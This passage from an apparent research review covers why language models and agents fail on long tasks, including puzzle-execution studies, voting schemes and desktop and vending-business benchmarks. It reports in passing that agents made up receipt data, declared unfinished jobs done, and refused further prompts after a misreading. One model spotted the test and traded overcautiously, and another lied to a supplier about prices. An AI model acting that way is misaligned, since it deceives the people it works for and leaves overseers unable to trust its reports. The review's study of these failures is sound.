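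Some models did stop early, but the evidence suggests that this wasn't the main cause of failure. In the eight-disk puzzle, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for only a fixed number of moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did badly with about eight disks or more.

The remaining objection is that the models could write a program to solve the puzzle. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out move by move. Knowing it already may be why supplying it didn't help. A program is the better choice for someone who only wants the list of moves, but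 Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps, and that such programs are probably in the training data.

### Why the collapse is so sudden

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell abruptly once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests pattern matching.

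The multiplication rule, which they also cite, undermines this argument, because a small, constant error rate is enough to make the success rate fall sharply as disks are added. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the success rate. At 99.5% accuracy per move, a model would solve 53% of puzzles with seven disks, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten.

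However, the error rate in the Apple study was not constant. If a model typically makes its first mistake around move 40 of the eight-disk puzzle, the same error rate would cause it to fail about four in ten five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude almost never failed the five-disk puzzle. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The models were evidently less accurate on larger puzzles, even in the early moves.

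Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether the collapse would persist with nothing to plan. They gave models the number of each move and a rule for which disk to move. The model writes the number in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, gives the disk. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. They labelled the disks at random to rule out memorised solutions and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

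Their explanation is that a transformer gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant parts of the text, and that these small errors build up until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which an error can go. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% over 50 moves, 63% over 100 and 22% over 200. Under the multiplication rule, a model with 63% accuracy over 100 moves would have about 80% over 50 and 40% over 200. Raju and Netrapalli report that the multiplication rule fits their data poorly and that their own formula fits well on most of the eight tasks they tried. A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit the data even if the explanation behind it is wrong, so the good fit is only modest support for theirs. But the experiment shows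 that the collapse doesn't depend on having to find a plan.

The limit was also not permanent. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size on its own, and 91% as part of a larger planning system.

### A million moves without an error

Models can still fail when asked for one move at a time instead of one long answer. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time, using a tool that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The models could also see every earlier move. They failed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues did not repeat their trials, so the exact point of failure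 is uncertain. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar when two copies of Gemini took turns. The pair struggled with four or more disks, mostly moving them back and forth without breaking any rules.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also asked for one move at a time, but started afresh for each move. Their system works like this:

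1. A program sends the model the rule for solving the puzzle, the current position and the last move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. The program throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collects more replies to the same request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It then sends the winning position to the model as the start of the next step.

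The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before it answers, and set k to 3. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so without voting it would have made about a thousand mistakes.

The model never saw its earlier replies, so self-conditioning could not occur. The error rate per move also stayed about the same in trials with more disks, unlike in the Apple study.

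Throwing away suspicious replies helped because they were much less reliable. Roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. These long replies were too rare to affect the average much, but they tended to cluster on the same steps, and voting works worst when several replies to the same step are wrong. When the researchers counted such replies, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than expected by chance.

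### The mathematics of voting

Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p. Suppose also that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case because wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to outvote.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so

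P(right wins) / P(wrong wins) = (p/(1 − p))^k.

One of the two answers is certain to win eventually, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

P(right wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/99. If k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 99³, or 970,000, steps. A run of 1,048,575 steps would then contain 1.08 wrong steps on average, and the chance of having no wrong steps is about e^(−1.08), or 34%. With k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time.

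| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Average wrong steps in the run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues could use k = 3 because their model was more accurate than this. At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of three gives a perfect run about 99.9% of the time.

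Voting also takes little compute. When p is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. With a required lead of k = 4, a step takes about 4.1 votes on average.

Voting stays cheap only if the steps are small, because two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly. If each reply had to contain 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get all of them right about once in 23,000 replies. The whole run would then cost roughly 23,000 times as much as with single moves, according to the formula Meyerson and colleagues derive.

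The result is about execution only, because people chose how to split the task, supplied the rule, and decided what information to pass from one call to the next. An ordinary computer program can solve the same puzzle in moments, so the method's value depends on whether it also works on tasks that no simple program can do. The researchers report promising early tests in which agents themselves split up large multiplication problems. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to split the work into steps small enough to vote on.

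The formula also needs p to be above 0.5 on every step, not just on average. One step in the million-move run took 18 rounds of voting before an answer got far enough ahead, although it used the same rule as every other step.

### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10.

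Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from the Apple study. A row contains n red checkers, a gap and n blue checkers. The goal is to swap the two colours by sliding a checker into the gap or jumping it over one checker of the other colour. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 with 13 checkers of each colour. As before, the prompt explained how to find each move.

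In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step, even with 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps, but once there were 12 checkers of each colour, it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. In most of these mistakes, it chose a correct move but left out a checker when writing a long row of identical letters. GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker instead. Different steps were hard for the two models, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle alone. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent these mistakes, but they didn't test this.

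Their remedy is to let the model look a little further ahead. The system first requests the next move in several separate calls and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. Otherwise, it requests the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. This can help because the model may get a move right when it starts from an earlier position, even if it gets the same move wrong when it starts from the current one. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

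| Method | 11 of each colour | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 never succeeded by voting on single moves but always succeeded with LEAD. However, LEAD used many more tokens. With 13 of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting.

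LEAD can also fail if every early reply contains the same error, because the system then accepts the error without looking ahead. This happened so often to GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers of each colour that the researchers raised the number of early replies to 70. That made unanimous errors rarer, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those puzzles.

The experiments also suggest that smaller steps aren't always better. On some of the longer puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make as many moves as it liked in each call than when it made only one. After a correct first move, its later moves were usually correct too. A model's earlier work can therefore help it as well as mislead it, and the best step size depends on the model.

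### Carrying four numbers through 196 calls

In the million-move run, a program carried the position from each step to the next. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether a model could keep track of such changes itself. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, carry out MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a code of 32 characters. MD5 starts with four large numbers and changes them over 64 rounds, each using the results of the one before. There is no known way to guess the code from the text, and a single mistake almost certainly ruins the answer.

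The model had tools for the arithmetic. It had to call them in the right order, copy the four numbers from one call to the next, and rearrange them after each round. A correct run takes 196 calls: two to set up, three in each round and two to finish.

Of the 34 runs that produced a code on one provider's servers, 21 were correct, or 62%. Under the multiplication rule, that corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no code, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, though some were test runs that the researchers abandoned. On another provider's servers, the same model completed only two of 73 runs and got both wrong. The model can therefore finish the task, but these figures don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would.

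The model did much better when it could see its own earlier reasoning. When the software removed that reasoning between calls, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same words in its ordinary messages didn't help. In the million-move experiment, the model did well without any history, probably because Meyerson's program gave it everything it needed at each step, whereas here it had to keep track of the four numbers itself.

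Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic tools with more copies of the model. Three copies did each calculation, and the system used the majority answer. It could still produce correct codes, because the vote removed most of the arithmetic mistakes. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the copy in charge made mistakes in keeping track of the numbers or its place in the procedure, and those runs still failed when all the arithmetic was corrected.

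Some of these failures were as systematic as the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 straight to round 48, and none of the successful runs contained this gap. The rounds come in four groups of 16, and the missing eight are the second half of the third group. If the model tends to skip the same rounds each time, voting on when to move on might confirm the mistake. A program that counted the rounds would prevent the skip.

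## Office tasks joined into longer jobs

A model carrying out MD5 has to keep track of only four numbers and its place in a list of rounds, while an agent doing office work has to keep track of open documents, half-filled forms and files in various folders. If the agent makes a mistake in one of these, the mistake stays there and can affect later steps.

Researchers noticed this problem soon after web agents became good at single tasks. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, a set of 50 web tasks that each join two to eight simple ones, such as ticking boxes, entering a password and closing a dialog. Three kinds of agent averaged 94% on the simple tasks but 24.9% on the joined ones. Under the multiplication rule, an agent with a 94% chance of completing each simple task would complete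 all eight 61% of the time, so combining the tasks must have caused extra errors. The agents had seen worked examples of the simple tasks but not of the joined ones, and they often skipped a necessary step. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised one agent's score on the joined tasks from 28.7% to 56.0%, so much of the weakness came from the models of the time.

### How ChainWorld joins desktop tasks

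OSWorld is a widely used test of agents that operate a desktop computer. The agent looks at screenshots, moves the mouse and types, and a program checks the result, such as the contents of a file. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, June 2026) joined OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks.

Joining tasks at random would not work, because one task can make the next impossible. A program therefore scored every ordered pair of tasks. It rejected a pair if the tasks needed different starting desktops, or if the first task permanently shut down an application. It lowered a pair's score if the first task might overwrite something the second relied on, and raised it if the second could use a file the first produced.

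The program then searched for chains and checked each one as a whole. If a long chain failed, the program dropped tasks from the end and tried again, which produced 148 of the 347 chains. Claude Opus 4.7 also read 389 candidate chains and rejected nine because no single person could plausibly have wanted everything in them. The chains are still a little artificial. Opus rated their naturalness about 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for 370 long requests that people wrote.

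Each agent tried every chain in two ways. In one, it saw all the tasks together and had a total of 75 steps times the number of tasks, which it could divide among them as it liked. In the other, it received the tasks one at a time, with 75 steps for each, and the desktop carried over from one task to the next. A chain counted as complete only if every task in it passed its check.

| Agent | How it saw the tasks | Single tasks done | Chains expected | Chains completed |
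|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Together | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 63% | 26% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Together | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One at a time | 50% | 14% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Together | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | One at a time | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Together | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One at a time | 23% | 2% | 2% |

The "expected" column applies the multiplication rule to the share of single tasks that the agent completed inside the chains. There were 119 chains of two tasks, 94 of three and 134 of four. When GPT-5.5 saw the tasks together, it completed 49% of them, so the rule predicts

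(119 × 0.49² + 94 × 0.49³ + 134 × 0.49⁴) / 347 ≈ 14%.

The agents nearly always completed slightly more chains than expected. That makes sense if some chains are easier than others, because an agent that succeeds at one task in an easy chain will probably succeed at the rest.

But the close match for GPT-5.5 is partly luck. Given the tasks together, it completed 24% of the chains of two, 4% of the chains of three and 13% of the chains of four, while the rule predicts 24%, 12% and 6%. Siu and colleagues draw no strong conclusions from the differences between lengths, because the three groups contain different tasks and each agent tried each chain only once under each condition.

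### What is lost before the multiplication

The calculation starts from the success rate inside the chains, which was already low, so this match doesn't rule out that joining tasks makes them harder. According to a table of Anthropic's figures on CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 completes 78.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, when it does them separately. If it had been as reliable inside the chains, the same calculation would give 49% of chains completed.

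So multiplication alone would lower GPT-5.5's score from 79% on single tasks to 49% on chains. Something else lowered it further, to 31% when the model received the tasks one at a time and to 15% when it received them all at once. If the figures were comparable, the composition gap would be 18 points in the first case and 34 in the second.

Scores on the chains and on OSWorld are only roughly comparable, because the chains don't contain a representative sample of OSWorld tasks. They use 189 of the 361 available tasks, each five to six times on average, so a few difficult tasks could lower the score considerably. About a fifth of OSWorld's tasks start from a desktop set up for the Chrome browser, but only 8% of the chains do. Four tasks that start from a desktop set up for a video player provide the starting point for 18 chains.

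Differences in how the researchers ran the agents may matter too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 76.2% on OSWorld-Verified, almost as high as GPT-5.5, but it completed only 18 to 23% of the tasks inside the chains. Either joining tasks hurts Gemini far more than GPT-5.5, or the ChainWorld setup didn't suit it. Kimi K2.5, which gentic.news lists at 63.3% on single tasks, could see only its latest screenshot, a serious handicap in a long job. Running the 189 tasks separately in the same setup would best settle the matter.

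*JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on separate and composed tasks that can span a phone and two computers. The best agent, which used open models, completed 42.4% of the separate tasks and 8.0% of the composed ones. The composed tasks had about three subtasks each. If the agent had a 42.4% chance of completing each subtask, independently of the others, it would complete all three 7.6% of the time (0.424³), which could explain nearly the whole drop. But the agent completed 16% of the composed tasks that stayed on one device, and only 2% of those where the work on one device depended on something from another.

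### Seeing the tasks together or one at a time

Three of the four agents completed significantly more chains when they received the tasks one at a time. The number of steps can't explain this, because agents that saw all the tasks together had just as many steps and more freedom in how to use them. A long prompt may have made each task harder, as it did when Wolf and colleagues put two programming problems in one context.

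The scoring may explain some of the difference. When the tasks came one at a time, the checker ran after each one, so a later task could not undo an earlier success. When they came together, the checker ran only at the end, and everything had to be right at that point. An agent that finished a spreadsheet and then damaged it during the next task would pass the spreadsheet check in the first setting but fail it in the second. Rerunning all the checks at the end of the one-at-a-time runs would show how often this happened.

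Siu and colleagues had language models sort 320 failed runs, 40 for each agent in each setting, by the main cause of failure.

| Main cause of failure | Tasks together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly right, but with a wrong value or format | 72% | 47% |
| Kept working on an early task and barely began the rest | 8% | 12% |
| Worked on several tasks without finishing them | 7% | 22% |
| Took at most one action on later tasks, then declared them done | 1% | 15% |
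| Wrote scripts or tests instead of the required output | 6% | 1% |
| Technical fault, such as a file that would not open | 4% | 2% |
| Other | 2% | 0% |

Near misses were the most common failure, making up 88% of GPT-5.5's failures when it saw the tasks together. An agent can also put a wrong value in a cell when it has only one task, so these failures don't necessarily come from joining tasks. The next three causes in the table do involve managing several tasks, and together they account for 16% of failures in one setting and 49% in the other.

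The percentages are shares of failed runs, and there were fewer failed runs in the setting where agents did better, so a higher percentage there doesn't necessarily mean more of these failures. Gemini and Opus also account for most of the runs in which an agent gave up on later tasks. They seem to have treated the job as finished before it was, much like the models Panda and colleagues tested, which stopped partway through long procedures.

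### Entering a pile of receipts

The tasks in a ChainWorld chain are all different, whereas *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests jobs in which an agent repeats nearly the same task many times, such as copying a pile of receipts into an expense report, marking a class's exam papers or listing bookings on an insurance claim. Each of the 100 jobs takes a person roughly 50 to 200 steps. The agent has to work out the repeated subtask for itself, apply it to every item, and finish with actions such as filling in a summary or sending the form.

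The researchers scored single fields, complete entries (such as one receipt with all its details) and whole jobs.

| Performer | Fields | Entries | Whole jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 with built-in computer use | 68% | 51% | 11.5% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 34% | 23% | 2.8% |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 16% | 0.6% |

Five other models, all small or older, completed no jobs. Multiplying the per-entry success rate explains much of GPT-5.4's low score. At 51% per entry, it would get every entry right in about 14% of jobs with three entries and under 4% of jobs with five. The human figures are harder to interpret, because people did slightly better on whole jobs than on entries. Their mistakes may have been concentrated in jobs with many entries, or the researchers may have scored jobs and entries differently.

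Some agents failed because they never worked out the procedure. One agent was supposed to fill in an expense report but clicked "Upload Receipt" before opening any receipts, so it had no date or amount to enter and made them up. Others understood how to make a single entry but lost track of the whole job. GPT-5.4 had to add five documents to an insurance claim, but it added two and moved on to the email. It typed the subject into the address field, attached nothing and never sent the message.

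An agent can also mistake finishing one entry for finishing the whole job. After it submits one of several invoices, the website may display a message such as "Invoice submitted successfully", and the agent stops.

### How one wrong entry spoils the next

The entries in a job depend on each other because they all go into the same form. If an agent puts a receipt in the wrong row, there may be no row left for the next one. Any wrong amount also makes the total wrong, even if the agent adds up the column correctly.

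How far a mistake spreads depends partly on how easily the agent can undo it. Wu and colleagues point out that a web form limits what an agent can do and usually lets it go back, while a stray drag or a misplaced paste can ruin a spreadsheet. GPT-5.4 got 67% of entries right on web forms, 29% in spreadsheets and 24% in documents. People's scores varied much less, from 83% on web forms to 76% in spreadsheets. These scores fit that explanation, but the spreadsheet and document jobs also required more cross-checking between sources, which the researchers say makes agents more likely to invent details.

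Splitting the job, an obvious remedy, lowered the share of correct entries from 25% to 16% when Wu and colleagues tried it with Agent S2.5 and GPT-5. One copy of the agent prepared the form and wrote an instruction for each item, a fresh copy handled each item in turn, and another did the final steps.

On one expense report, the first four copies entered their receipts correctly, but the fifth classed the uploaded receipts as wrong and deleted them. It then looked for the files in the wrong folder, couldn't find them and reported failure. The sixth copy had no record of this. It found a form with all the numbers filled in and no receipts attached, so it treated its job as only uploading a receipt, uploaded one and reported success.

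Meyerson and colleagues also started afresh for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, but their system put every move to a vote before passing the new position on. In the expense report, each copy of the agent continued from whatever the last one had left on the screen. Starting afresh protects an agent from its predecessor's confused reasoning, but any mistakes in the form remain, and the agent no longer has the history that might explain them.

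### Showing the agent how

Because the entries in a job are similar, an agent might learn the procedure by watching a person do a few of them. A full recording is too big to be useful, since even one entry takes about 30 steps and 9 million tokens of text and images. Wu and colleagues therefore turned the recording into a map of the procedure. Each point describes one step and has screenshots attached, and the links show which action leads from one step to the next. The agent always sees a written outline of the whole procedure, and at each step it also gets the screenshots for the part that best matches what it plans to do.

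With one demonstration, Agent S2.5 got 41% of entries right instead of 25%, and its score on business expense reports rose from 40% to 60%. GPT-5.4 mini, a much weaker agent, improved from 7% to 19%. The demonstration also helped when the researchers split the job among several copies of Agent S2.5, but the copies scored only 27%, well below the 41% that one copy scored alone.

A demonstration almost gives the agent a correct plan, so these gains suggest that some of the failures came from poor planning. But the agent still got more than half of its entries wrong. It could depart from the demonstration, which then couldn't help it return to the correct steps. The researchers measured the gains on fields and entries, not on whole jobs, where one remaining mistake means failure.

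A reliable list of what remains to be done can also help. *AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a phone. One agent had to complete three items from a note but stopped after two, and another deleted the events on every Saturday instead of just the coming one. The paper's own agent first writes an outline in ordinary language, structured like a computer program. For example, the outline may tell the agent to read the note, store the items under the name "task_list" and repeat some steps for each item. The outline also determines what the agent can safely forget. On 19 long tasks, some of which repeat a subtask 10 or 20 times, this agent held up well, while the others did far worse than on short tasks.

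### What newer agents have overtaken

Agents have passed the human baseline of 72.4% on single desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, and the best agent system at 90.2%. An agent that completes 86% of single tasks would complete about 64% of chains as long as those in ChainWorld, if joining the tasks caused no extra failures.

Short office jobs in a browser are now close to solved. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading a value on the screen, and the agents usually still reported the work as done. Such a mistake does little harm in a single task but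 is dangerous in a longer job, because the agent has no warning to go back before it uses the wrong value again.

The ChainWorld and OS-Marathon scores come from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and models of a similar age or older, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now. Newer models have made rapid progress on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long jobs such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an old report. A typical job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. In June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs. According to Steel.dev, Claude Fable 5.1 has since completed 41.7%, although Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run.

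Agents score much higher when they get credit for partly finished work. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on that measure, and OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per job. The gap between partial and full success would be far wider if errors were independent. An OSWorld 2.0 job averages about 27 checkpoints, and an agent that passed each one independently 78% of the time would pass all 27 about once in 800 jobs. Fable 5.1 did so in about two jobs out of five, so its missed checkpoints must be concentrated in some of the jobs.

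There is also room for improvement on AutomationBench, which simulates office tasks that span several applications. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, up from 17.1% for the previous version, according to Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users*.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents tested in June often failed because they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed an email that arrived halfway through, or guessed when they should have asked the user. They also skipped the final check and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate the software.

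## A simulated vending business and where failed runs go wrong

Running a shop, unlike filing an expense report, has no point at which the work is finished, so an agent that makes a mistake usually has plenty of time to fix it if it notices.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this by giving language models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order stock by email, set prices, keep the machine full and collect the cash. A helper agent does the physical work, such as restocking. Customers buy less when prices are too high, and sales also vary with the weather and the day of the week.

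None of these jobs is hard. But a run can last 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, while the agent sees only the latest 30,000. To keep information longer, it can use a notepad and two searchable stores.

### Five runs of the same model

Each model ran the business five times, and one person ran it once. The table gives their final worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at the wholesale price.

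| Performer | Average worth | Worst run | Average items sold | Fewest items sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Sonnet's average was more than twice the person's result, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs. In its best run, it tracked the daily sales of each product and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. The same model had the same tools and instructions each time, so a lack of skill at the individual jobs can't explain the bad runs. A single human run can't show how much people's results vary, although the person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried.

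### How the runs derailed

Most of the failures began the same way. The agent ordered goods and received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told its helper to stock the machine. The goods sometimes arrived later in the day, in which case the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait for the delivery notice or check the storeroom again, but it often looked for another explanation.

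In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misread the rules. It thought the business had failed after ten days without a sale, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 daily charges continued, it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused every prompt to continue. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

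Other agents failed differently after the same kind of mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, shortly before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini started typing its tool requests as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. This looks like self-conditioning, since each failed request added another bad example to the context.

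Agents also lost track of orders. Even in its most profitable run, Sonnet bought new goods when the machine ran low instead of using what it already had in storage.

Recovery was rare but possible. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. By message 1,081, it had noticed that the supplier's delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It had read that email before but hadn't compared the two dates. It then tried again and made some sales.

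### Was a full context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents failed because their 30,000-token windows filled up. They compared the average day each model's window filled with the average day its sales stopped. Across nine models the correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled.

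Gemini 2.0 Pro has a large effect on that correlation because it stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its window until day 111. Without it, the published averages for the other eight models give a correlation of about 0.81. The low correlation is therefore poor evidence that full windows don't cause failure. The higher figure doesn't prove that they do, because a model that uses fewer messages per day will both fill its window and stop selling on later days.

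A full context window could also do harm, either because a long text confuses the model or because the model can no longer see old facts. Backlund and Petersson argue mainly against confusion. The models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, and confusion should have set in while the text was still growing. The timing does not rule out forgetting, which would start only once the window was full, since seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point.

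There is also some evidence against forgetting as the cause. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context window, although five runs per setting are weak evidence when runs differ so much. The delivery mistake often happened within days of the order, so forgetting isn't needed to explain it.

Forgetting may matter more in a real business. In 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window.

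### What newer models have overcome

The current version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their bank balance at the end. It is harder than the earlier version because suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. But agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) with newer ones from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026).

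| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

In the original test, the leading models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the top models now use them at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. Total collapses also seem to have stopped, at least for GPT-6 Astra. Its average has a margin of plus or minus $1,074, and that margin would be at least three times as wide if even one run in five had ended near the starting $500.

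These results don't show that agents have stopped misreading delivery dates, because agents may still make that mistake and then recover. Andon Labs notes that models still misremember prices all the time.

Bargaining now affects scores a great deal, so a lower score no longer means a run broke down. Fable 5.2 came twelfth. According to 新智元, it identified the test, recalled details from the original paper, and treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible traps. It placed small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

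Dishonesty can raise a score too. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, warns that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the test, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, nearly four times the best score so far. The figure is calculated, and nobody has earned that much in an actual run.

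### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Someone has to read the whole record of a run to find where it went wrong. Wang and colleagues traced each of 95 failed runs to its first fault in a November 2026 study, which also found unused evidence in most of them. Most of the runs came from teams of agents answering research questions.

In the 88 runs where the timing could be measured, the first fault came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of first faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and another 26% were fabrications. For example, some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key or file name, and the tool reported success anyway.

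The method behind the 18% figure favours early steps, because the researchers looked for the earliest fault that contributed to each failure. Many of the runs were also short. Of the 88, 59 came from a system with a median run length of nine steps, where 18% of the way through is about the second step. The study is therefore better evidence that agents carry on after a fault than it is about what happens in very long runs.

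In 68 runs (72%), the records contained evidence against the error, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on anyway. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

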